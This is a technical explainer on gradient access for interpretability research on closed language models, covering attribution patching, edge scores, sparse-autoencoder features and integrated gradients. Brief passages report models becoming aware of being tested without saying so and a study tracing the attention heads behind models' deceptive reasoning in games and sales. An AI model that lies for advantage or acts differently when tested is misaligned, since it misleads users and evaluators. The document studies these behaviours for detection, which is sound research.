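# What a gradient interface must expose for attribution and optimization research on language models

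## Gradients of what, with respect to what

A gradient interface is a service that runs a language model forward and backward on request and returns derivatives of the model's behaviour, or numbers computed from them, while the weights stay with the developer. The derivatives measure how much a chosen output would change if a chosen quantity inside the model changed slightly. Researchers use them to find which parts of a model produce a given answer, to push a model towards different behaviour, and to search for prompts with unusual effects. They can do all of this on their own machines if the weights are public, but most widely deployed models don't allow it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) observes that the interfaces to those models expose log-probabilities over output tokens at best.

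A gradient is always the gradient of one quantity with respect to another, so a developer can grant some kinds of gradient access and withhold others. A service that offers one pairing may be useless to someone who needs a different one. To see which pairings exist, it helps to follow the computation through the model once in each direction.

### The forward pass

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Each token has an integer index that selects one row of the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, several thousand numbers long in a large model.

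The vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has dozens of layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice:

x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + MLP(x)

Most models also normalize x before each step. An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every position so far, converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. Only heads move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and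 multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the model's neurons.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies the result, the final hidden state h, by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with h is that token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities:

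p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The log-probability of token i is therefore z(i) − log Σ exp(z(j)). The second term is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

Any intermediate tensor along this route is an activation. A site is a named point where someone could read, replace or differentiate an activation, such as the output of head 7 in layer 12 at the fourth token.

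A toy output layer has a vocabulary of three tokens and takes a hidden state with two entries, h = (1, 0). The unembedding rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). Their dot products with h give logits of 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of the logits are about 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 4.086, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### The backward pass

Let L be the objective, the single number whose gradient the researcher wants. The gradient of L with respect to a vector x is the list of partial derivatives ∂L/∂x(i), one for each entry of x. If x changes by a small vector d, L changes by roughly the dot product of the gradient and d.

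A model is a long chain of simple steps. Suppose one step turns x into y. The Jacobian J of that step is the table of all its derivatives ∂y(i)/∂x(j), and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂y

Backpropagation applies this rule one operation at a time, from the objective back towards the input. Each operation has a routine that takes a vector at its output and computes the matching vector at its input. This computation is a vector-Jacobian product, and it avoids building J, which would hold 64 million numbers for a map between vectors of 8,000 entries. The vector that goes in is the cotangent, the derivative of the objective with respect to the tensor where the pass starts. Most programmers never handle a cotangent because they start at the objective, where it is 1, but the pass can start at any tensor if the programmer supplies the cotangent.

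In the toy layer the step from h to the logits is a matrix multiplication, so the gradient at h is the sum of the three unembedding rows, each multiplied by its entry in the cotangent:

| Objective | Cotangent at the logits (A, B, C) | Gradient at h |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Log-probability of A | (0.335, −0.245, −0.090) | (0.425, −0.155) |

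The cotangent for the log-probability is (1, 0, 0) minus the three probabilities, because raising any logit also raises the normalizing term. As a check, moving h from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0) raises the log-probability of A by about 0.0042, which is 0.01 times 0.425. In the first row of the table, the gradient of a single logit at h is row A itself, so a service that returns it reveals part of its weights.

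One backward pass from one cotangent yields the gradient at every earlier site, since the computation has to pass through all of them anyway. Different objectives generally need different cotangents, and each cotangent needs its own pass, so computing the full table of derivatives of 100,000 logits would take 100,000 passes.

The backward pass has its own version of the residual stream, in which each layer adds a correction to the cotangent it receives from the layer above. If the layer computes x + f(x) in the forward pass, it maps an incoming cotangent v to v + Jᵀv in the backward pass, where J is the Jacobian of f.

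### Parameters, activations, inputs

The same cotangents serve three different targets.

Training needs gradients with respect to the model's parameters, or weights. For a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product of the cotangent at y with the input x, summed over token positions. In the toy layer, with the logit difference as the objective, this is a three-by-two table with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). The table has the same shape as the unembedding matrix but does not depend on the values in rows A, B and C. For a whole model, the parameter gradient has one entry per weight.

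Attribution and steering methods need gradients with respect to activations. These are far smaller than parameter gradients, with a separate vector for each site and token position. A parameter gradient sums over positions, so it doesn't show which position mattered, as attribution requires. A researcher who also had every input vector x could recover the per-position gradients with linear algebra if the vectors were linearly independent, which requires that the prompt have no more tokens than x has entries. This would be wasteful, because the backward pass already computes those gradients, and a service that returns only activation gradients can skip the parameter half of the pass, which takes about as much compute as the activation half.

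Prompt optimization and saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its influence on the output, need gradients with respect to the input. In image models the input is a grid of pixel values, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that follow the gradient of an adversarial objective with respect to those pixels. In language models the input is a sequence of integer token indices. The output has no derivative with respect to an integer, so the earliest differentiable point is the embedding vector. Mathematically, the gradient there is an activation gradient at the first site in the model. In practice, access to it can be a separate permission, because an interface that accepts only text doesn't let the researcher submit a modified vector.

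### What access taxonomies mean by "gradients"

Most writing about access for outside researchers does not draw these distinctions. The most detailed attempt is still the taxonomy in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). It sorts access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and information about the model, and it lists gradients separately under inspecting internals. The entry describes them as the gradients of a given loss function with respect to the model's weights, which the researcher observes without applying the resulting update.

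That is the training gradient, which the methods in the coming sections don't use. Bucknall and Trager's own examples of publications that rely on gradient access include Neel Nanda's 2023 post on attribution patching, which differentiates with respect to activations, and the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, which optimizes an input image. A developer who built the feature exactly as the entry describes it could not support either method.

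The work behind the taxonomy explains some of the looseness. Bucknall and Trager coded 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers in the sample, none worked through an API alone; their authors had either built the model or downloaded it. Interviewees who saw standard methods emerging in interpretability thought these centred on activations, with weights and gradients less important. So gradients were a minor item on a long list, and the recommendations leave them out. Bucknall and Trager ask developers for five things beyond ordinary sampling:

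- more information about each model
- logits and a choice of sampling algorithms
- stable versions that stay available
- fine-tuning
- families of related models

They omit access to internals on the grounds that it is sensitive and that the methods which use it were immature.

The second reason is dated. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, in which tools that read activations found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to intermediate activations, fine-tuning and endpoints with built-in steering. The piece mentions gradients only where it cites EU rules.

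Later taxonomies are, if anything, vaguer. Casper and colleagues define white-box access as full access to a system, "weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune", but don't specify what the gradients are with respect to. They discuss attacks on both inputs and internal representations, so they had several targets in mind. They also describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run arbitrary procedures on a model indirectly without being able to copy its parameters. A gradient interface is a limited version of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels for evaluators and put gradients in the highest, describing them as "training signals", which again suggests gradients with respect to weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable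 Scientific Inference?* (2026) groups gradients with training data and checkpoints as material for studying how training data shapes behaviour, and parameter gradients are a natural tool for that question.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act, is probably the text with the most practical weight. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", and extends this to independent external evaluators. The chapter does not define "gradients", so a provider could arguably supply them by returning the gradient of one loss with respect to one weight matrix.

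Tier names don't fill the gap because authors define them differently, so an agreement that promises only "grey-box access" leaves gradient access unspecified. Charnock and colleagues reserve gradients for white-box access. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing as evidence for safety claims, lists them under grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means deployment logs and system prompts, with no model internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead measures access as the number of hidden layers available, counted inward from the output. This is better because it identifies sites in the model, but it doesn't specify what the auditor may compute there.

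### Four questions for any interface

A usable specification has to answer four questions.

1. Which sites? The answer should name layers, components and token positions, and state whether the list includes the input embeddings and any vector that the researcher adds. Small ambiguities matter here: the final hidden state has one gradient before the last normalization and a different one after it.

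2. Which objectives? A fixed-loss interface offers a short list, usually cross-entropy on chosen target tokens, which is the negative of their log-probability. A more general one accepts logit differences or the activation of a single neuron. The most general lets researchers compute any function of the returned activations on their own machines and send back the cotangent.

3. Which backward rules? Some methods deliberately change the backward pass. The usual tool is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating while leaving the forward pass alone. Apply one to the normalizing term in the toy layer and the log-probability of A is still about −0.41, but its gradient at h changes from (0.425, −0.155) to (1, 0).

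4. What is returned? It could be the raw gradient at each site, or a number computed from it on the server, such as its dot product with another vector. In a model with 80 layers and a stream 8,192 entries wide, the raw gradients of the residual stream for a 1,000-token prompt, at one site per layer, come to about 655 million numbers, or 1.3 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. One dot product per layer and position comes to 80,000 numbers.

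## Attribution patching: gradients at every internal component

Attribution patching estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a particular answer. It needs access to many sites in the model, because a researcher may want a score for every attention head or neuron at every token position.

Attribution patching approximates activation patching, a slower and more direct experiment that starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the clean prompt gives the city as Barcelona and leaves the country for the model to fill in, and the corrupted prompt gives Beijing instead. The researcher runs the clean prompt again but overwrites one activation, say the output of one head at the city token, with its value from the corrupted run. If Spain's probability relative to China's drops, that head's output matters for the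 answer.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each activation it tests. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, so testing them all for one pair of prompts would take as many forward passes. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The procedure and where it comes from

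1. Run the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt forward, and store the activations at the chosen sites in both runs.
2. Compute the objective on the clean run, for example the logit of Spain minus the logit of China.
3. Run one backward pass from that objective, and store the gradient at each chosen site.
4. At each site, subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient.

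The result is an estimate of how much the objective would change if the researcher patched only that site. The last step doesn't need the model weights, so it can run on either side of the interface.

The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. Let a be the clean activation at a site, a′ the corrupted one and d = a′ − a the difference. Treat the objective L as a function of this activation, with everything upstream fixed. Then

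L(a + d) = L(a) + d · g + ½ dᵀHd + …

where g is the gradient of L at a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Activation patching measures L(a + d) − L(a) exactly. Attribution patching keeps only d · g, so it is accurate when d is small or when L is close to a straight line between a and a′.

A model with a single activation a shows the error in the first-order estimate. Let L = a², with a = 3 on the clean run and a′ = 1 on the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted value changes L from 9 to 1, so the true effect is −8. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at a = 3, which is 6, by the change in activation, which is −2, and estimates an effect of −12. The estimate differs from the true effect by 4 because it omits the second-order term.

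Patching in the other direction puts the clean value into the corrupted run. The true effect is +8, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is +4. The backward pass has to run on the prompt that receives the patch, and the choice of prompt changes the estimate. Researchers use both directions. Kramár and colleagues put corrupted activations into the clean run, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of whether circuits are consistent and specific to a task, computes its gradients on the corrupted prompt. An interface should therefore let researchers compute gradients on either prompt.

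The subtraction pairs activations by token position, so the prompts need equal numbers of tokens or a rule for matching them. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) compares whole sentences of different lengths and extends the shorter one with further text until every position has a counterpart. When Kramár and colleagues average over many prompt pairs, they first take the absolute value of each score, because a component can raise one answer and lower another, and the signed scores can cancel. This is impossible if a service sums scores over a batch before returning them.

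The objective matters too. Kramár and colleagues mostly use the negative log-probability of the correct token. They note that a logit difference might suit the method better because it is linear in the final logits, though it depends on which wrong token the researcher picks. (KL divergence from the clean output, a common choice for activation patching, has zero gradient on the clean run.)

### Scores for nodes

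In this literature, a node is any component that gets its own score, which requires a gradient at that component. Kramár and colleagues treat each neuron and each head's query, key, value and output as separate nodes at every token position. Coarser nodes include the output of a whole MLP layer and the residual stream.

"Neuron" is ambiguous here, because a neuron has one value before the nonlinear function and another after it. Suppose the function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and that each unit of the neuron's output raises the objective by 5. If the neuron's input is −1 on the clean run and 2 on the corrupted run, its output rises from 0 to 2. Exact patching gives an effect of 10 at either site. The gradient estimate after the ReLU is also 2 × 5 = 10, but the estimate before it is 0, because the ReLU's slope is 0 at −1.

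Kramár and colleagues chose the site after the nonlinearity for this reason. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also supports this choice. A second-order correction removed 56–67% of the error for neurons measured before the nonlinearity, but only 2–7% after it, where the first-order estimate was already nearly linear. A service that offers only one neuron site should offer the one after the nonlinearity.

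### Scores for edges

Node scores show which components matter but not how they connect. An edge runs from an upstream component u to a downstream component v. Its effect is the change in the objective when v receives u's corrupted output while every other component receives u's clean output. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, a gradient estimate of this effect. Keeping the edges with the largest scores gives a circuit, a small subgraph that should account for the behaviour.

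There appear to be far too many edges for this, but the residual stream makes it cheap. Because v reads a sum of everything upstream, and the derivative of a sum is the same with respect to each of its terms, every edge into v shares one gradient:

score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient at v's input)

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate destinations. Those edges start at only 157 components and end at 445 inputs, so 157 output differences and 445 gradients per token position are enough to compute every score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still presents the method in this form.

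A standard backward pass doesn't keep the gradient at v's input, because all the heads in a layer normally share one input tensor and backpropagation adds their gradients together. To keep the gradients separate, the service has to give each query, key and value computation its own copy of the stream, taken before normalization. It also has to return each head's output as it enters the stream, after multiplication by the head's output matrix.

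### Saturated attention and the query-key correction

The gradient estimate is often badly wrong for queries and keys, because their effect passes straight into a softmax. For example, if a head has attention scores of 10 and 0 for two tokens, the first token gets a weight of 0.99995. If patching the first token's key lowers its score to 0, its weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.49995. But the slope of the softmax at the original scores is only about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

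Kramár and colleagues avoid this by computing the softmax exactly and applying the gradient only after it. Their improved method, AtP*, handles a query as follows:

1. Combine the query from the corrupted run with the keys from the clean run, and compute new attention weights.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights.
3. Take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of the objective at the attention weights.

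Keys require more bookkeeping because changing one key changes one score for each query from that position onwards. The researcher recomputes the softmax for all those queries and adds up the results. A naive implementation takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues give an algorithm that reduces this to the square, and the whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

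A service that supports the correction must return queries and keys from both runs, attention weights from the clean run, and gradients at the attention weights after the softmax. With these, the researcher doesn't need the model's parameters. Many models rotate queries and keys according to token position before comparing them, so the service should return the rotated versions. Fast attention code usually doesn't store the full table of attention weights, in which case the server must switch to a slower implementation for these requests.

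AtP* also includes GradDrop, a change to the backward pass that comes up later with other changes of that kind.

### What the residual stream alone can give

A developer might prefer to expose only the residual stream, which still lets researchers score individual components. When a component adds its output to the stream, the gradient at that output equals the gradient of the stream just after the addition. With the stream's gradient at two sites per layer (after attention and after the MLP), a researcher can score the output of any attention or MLP layer. They can also score individual heads if the service returns each head's output from the forward passes. In models that normalize a layer's output before adding it to the stream, such as Gemma 2, the gradient at the unnormalized output differs from the stream's gradient.

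Each layer adds its own term to the residual stream's gradient, so subtracting the stream's gradient after an MLP layer from its gradient before that layer gives the gradient at the MLP's input. Scoring edges into that MLP requires this gradient.

The same subtraction across an attention layer gives only a total for all its heads. If one head's input has a gradient of 3 and another's has −3, the total is 0 and the researcher can't detect either one. In GPT-2 small, 31,320 of the 32,491 edges end at attention heads, so a service that exposes only the stream leaves out about 96% of the edge scores. The researcher can't compute neuron gradients either, because a neuron's gradient is the dot product of the stream's gradient with the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and that vector is part of the private weights.

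| What gets a score | Where the gradient must be | Are residual-stream gradients enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | The stream | Yes |
| Attention or MLP layer output | The stream just after the output joins it | Yes |
| Single head's output | The same site | Yes, with the head's output from both runs |
| Neuron | The neuron, after the nonlinearity | No |
| Query, key or value | The query, key or value | No |
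| Edge into an MLP layer | The MLP's input | Yes, by subtraction |
| Edge into a head | The head's separate query, key and value inputs | No |
| Query or key with the AtP* correction | Attention weights after the softmax | No |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature on the stream | The stream | Yes |

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The last row of the table is probably the best argument for residual-stream gradients. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

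x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + r

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, b is a constant, and r is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. On any given token, most fᵢ are zero.

If feature i gets slightly stronger, x moves along dᵢ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the objective with respect to fᵢ is dᵢ · g, where g is the gradient at x. The attribution score is

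(fᵢ on the corrupted run − fᵢ on the clean run) × (dᵢ · g)

In the toy output layer from the previous section, the gradient of the logit difference between A and B was g = (1, −1). If a feature has decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), then dᵢ · g = −0.2. If its strength is 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, its score is (0 − 2) × (−0.2) = 0.4, so removing the feature would raise the logit difference by 0.4. This estimate is exact here because everything after the feature is linear.

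The service returns the activation x from both runs and one gradient vector, and the researcher can compute the rest locally with their own encoder and decoder. Scoring 65,000 features takes 65,000 dot products and no further requests. The feature scores and the score of the leftover r sum to the score of the whole activation x, so the researcher can see how much of the effect the autoencoder misses.

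The algebra is the same as for a neuron, with the neuron's output vector in place of dᵢ, but the researcher owns the decoder, whereas the developer owns the neuron. Scores between features in different layers are harder to compute because they need the later feature as the objective.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) use the same dot product to decide where to steer a model. For behaviours such as backtracking in a chain of reasoning, they compute a candidate vector at every layer, take its dot product with the residual-stream gradient, and average the magnitude over 500 reasoning chains. They then steer at the layer with the highest score, ignoring early layers whose vectors mostly reflect the input tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 12 for all four behaviours they steered. The search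 needs gradients at one site per layer.

### How good are the estimates?

In 2023, Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. On two of them, it recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search built on exact activation patching. On the third, a version of ACDC did better. But when they compared the gradient scores with exact patching scores on one task, one set explained only about a quarter of the variation in the other (R² = 0.27). The worst errors they examined involved edges from the embeddings, where the objective curved between the clean and corrupted values and the gradient overstated the effect.

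A poor approximation can still do better at finding circuits, because this requires only that important edges rank above unimportant ones. A few very inaccurate magnitudes can greatly lower R² without changing the ranking much. The hand-made circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a method can agree with them and still be wrong about the model. It seems safest to take the 2023 result as evidence for using gradients to rank components and against reading the scores as effect sizes.

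Kramár and colleagues built their 2024 method around that distinction. They rank all nodes by the gradient estimate, then patch them exactly, starting from the top. This step, which they call verification, catches each false positive, a component with a high score but no real effect, at the expense of one forward pass. False negatives are the serious problem, because nobody checks components near the bottom of the list.

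They traced these misses to the saturation described above and to cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a node raises the objective by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

Their tests used Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the most important nodes. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random groups of nodes, and AtP* improved on it. On Pythia-12B, with the city prompts, most of the improvement for attention nodes came from the query-key correction. Results were only somewhat worse for a pair of unrelated text snippets. AtP* looked notably worse when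 they patched in the other direction on a task about who received an object, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

These results are old and come from small models, but newer measurements support the same caution. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. Attribution patching's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the full spread of true effects. It understated the effect of one GPT-2 head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th, so a researcher who verified only attribution patching's top 20 would have missed it.

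Attribution patching does even worse on some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with exact patching on models that control robots. For one model, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative one. The comparison includes the effects of patching layers, and Kramár and colleagues had already suggested that attribution patching would work less well on large components than on heads or neurons. Researchers with a new model should therefore run some exact patches before trusting any gradient scores.

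Exact patches can also help correct the estimates for components that were not patched. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt the errors of many components share a sign. Its method patches 256 neurons per layer exactly. Some are sampled from all parts of the ranking, and their median error is used to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The rest are the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same computing time for verification alone, this reduced error by 17–26% on Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative, because a correction based only on the top-ranked neurons increased the error in eight of nine settings.

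Gradients alone would give researchers a ranking they can't check. To verify it, they need the service to overwrite a chosen activation during a forward pass and return the new value of the objective.

### What researchers use it for now

Researchers now routinely use attribution patching as a first step to produce a shortlist for slower experiments. In a recent study of deception, for example, Merrill and Srivastava placed four open reasoning models in situations where lying gave them an advantage, such as a card game and a used-car sale, and located the sentence at which a model's reasoning became much more likely to end in deception. For each such sentence, they sampled an honest alternative from the same starting point. They then scored every attention head by the estimated effect of swapping in its activations from the honest version, using an objective based on the probability of the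 deceptive sentence.

The gradients only suggested which heads might matter, so the researchers tested the top-ranked heads with exact patching. They patched groups of doubling size and chose the smallest that at least halved the average per-token probability of the deceptive sentence on validation examples from the card game. The chosen group contained between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads, depending on the model. In the four situations not used for selection, patching the same heads cut that probability by 31–77%, while random groups of equal size typically cut it by less than 15%.

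Work on steering uses the method to study how an intervention takes effect. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study of vectors that change whether a model refuses a request, scores both nodes and edges. It averages gradients at several points between the two inputs instead of relying on the gradient at a single point.

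## Integrated gradients: gradients at points no text produces

Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients at several points between two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) for scoring the inputs of image and text models, and researchers have since applied it to components inside language models. It corrects some of the errors of a single gradient, but most of the points it needs lie between two prompts and don't correspond to any prompt.

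### The average gradient along a line

The method compares an input x with a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) travels in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If F is the objective, the attribution for entry i is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x(i) dα

where ∂F/∂x(i) is the derivative at the moving point. In practice, the researcher picks m points along the line and averages over them:

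IG(i) ≈ (x(i) − x′(i)) × (1/m) Σ ∂F/∂x(i)

The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because F changes at a rate of Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) ∂F/∂x(i) per unit of α, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with single gradients using the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the true change is 1. The gradient at the input is 0, so a single-gradient estimate is 0 × 2 = 0. The gradient at the baseline is 1, which gives an estimate of 2. Four steps, each at the middle of its interval, give the right answer:

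| x | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 = 1. When there are few steps, their placement affects the result. The sum in the 2017 paper uses the gradient at the end of each interval. With four steps (at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) and the usual convention that the slope at the corner is 0, it gives 0.5 instead of 1. With a hundred steps, it gives 0.98. A service that does the averaging itself should state which summation rule it uses.

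The same averaging corrects the estimate in the earlier example, where L = a² and patching moved a from 3 to 1. The gradients at the two ends gave estimates of −12 and −4, but the true change was −8. The average gradient along the line is 4, which gives 4 × (−2) = −8.

Any smooth path from baseline to input, not only the straight line, gives attributions with the right total, but different paths can divide that total differently. For example, with the objective min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is always the smaller on the straight line, so it gets all the credit. If x₁ moves to 1 first and x₂ moves afterwards, the objective changes only while x₂ is moving, so x₂ gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables equally, but they acknowledge that averaging over several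 paths can satisfy the same axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### What the service has to accept

The model can run forward from the embedding halfway between "Barcelona" and "Beijing", but that vector is not a row of the embedding matrix. If an interface accepts only text, a researcher can get correct gradients at both prompts and still be unable to integrate between them. In the example above, they would know that the slope is 1 at one end and 0 at the other, but not where it changes.

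The most general interface accepts any matrix of embedding vectors, runs the model forward from it and returns the gradients. However, the researcher then needs the real embeddings to construct the intermediate points, and those are private weights. For most uses, it is probably enough for the researcher to send two prompts and a list of α values, and for the server to blend the embeddings. The server can also average the gradients before returning them, so twenty steps would take no more bandwidth than one.

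To integrate over an internal activation, the server must overwrite the activation with a blend of its values from two runs, continue the forward pass and return the gradient at the blend. A service that supports exact activation patching already has most of what this requires, because an exact patch is a blend with all the weight on one run.

### Choosing a baseline and a number of steps

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They note that this isn't a valid input but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. For a translation model, they kept the start and end markers and set everything else to zero.

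That advice doesn't transfer easily to current language models. Most of them normalize the stream before the first attention layer, so halving every embedding barely changes what that layer receives. Much of the change along the path can then happen very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps miss it. For models that add a position vector to each embedding, the specification must also define whether the baseline is zero before or after that addition.

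Circuit researchers usually avoid both problems by using a corrupted prompt as the baseline. The position vectors are then the same at both ends of the path, and the attribution explains something more specific, such as why the model scores "Spain" above "China".

Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though the translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Circuit researchers use far fewer. For example, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use five in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They suggest that a clean and a corrupted prompt are closer together than a photograph and a black image, and that choosing the right edges may not require an accurate integral.

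### Integrating over inputs or over activations

Hanna and colleagues call their method EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It keeps the edge score from the previous section but changes the gradient:

score(u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (average gradient at v's input)

The average covers five blends of the two prompts' embeddings, which are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The last is the clean prompt, so using a single step would reproduce plain edge attribution patching. Blending also makes KL divergence from the clean output usable as an objective, since its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt.

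The number of passes does not depend on model size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) could therefore apply EAP-IG to many training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because each pass took too much compute.

Completeness holds for the input scores but not for the edge scores. The inputs move in a straight line at constant speed, while an internal activation can change speed or direction along the way. Suppose the input x rises from 0 to 1, an internal activation is a = x², and the objective is a². Both a and the objective change by 1. The objective's gradient with respect to a is 2x², which averages 2/3 along the path, so the score is 0.67. The score is too low because a changes fastest near the end, where the gradient is largest, but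 EAP-IG weights every step equally.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) corrects this by multiplying each step's gradient by the distance the activation moves during that step, which gives an older measure called conductance. With enough steps, the example gives 1, and the scores of any set of edges that separates the input from the output add up to the total change. The service must return both activations and gradients at every step, or compute the products itself, because the average gradient is no longer enough.

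The alternative is to blend the activation itself and leave everything upstream unchanged. Completeness then holds at that site, meaning the scores of its entries add up to the exact effect of patching the whole site. One forward pass would measure that total directly, so the integral is worth computing only to divide the total among thousands of neurons or features.

This takes a lot of compute because activations that depend on one another can't be blended in the same pass. GPT-2 small has 37 groups of sites to process in turn: the embeddings, plus the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream in each of 12 layers. At five steps per group, that makes 185 backward passes instead of five. A model with 80 layers would need 1,205.

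### How much does EAP-IG help?

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks. They scored every edge, built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges, and replaced the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains after this replacement, scaled so that 1 matches the intact model and 0 matches a fully corrupted run. They included circuits built from exact patching scores in the comparison.

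| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Who received an object | Exact patching soon passed 0.8; both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 |
| Gender stereotypes about professions | Both gradient methods passed 0.8, but trailed exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| A later year than the one given | EAP-IG led plain attribution patching by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Country of a capital | EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size |
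| Subject-verb agreement | Plain attribution patching scored 0 until 1,000 edges |
| Category of a word | Plain attribution patching was only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG with KL divergence got there |

Plain attribution patching failed on subject-verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Without that edge, many heads in the circuit had no input from the prompt.

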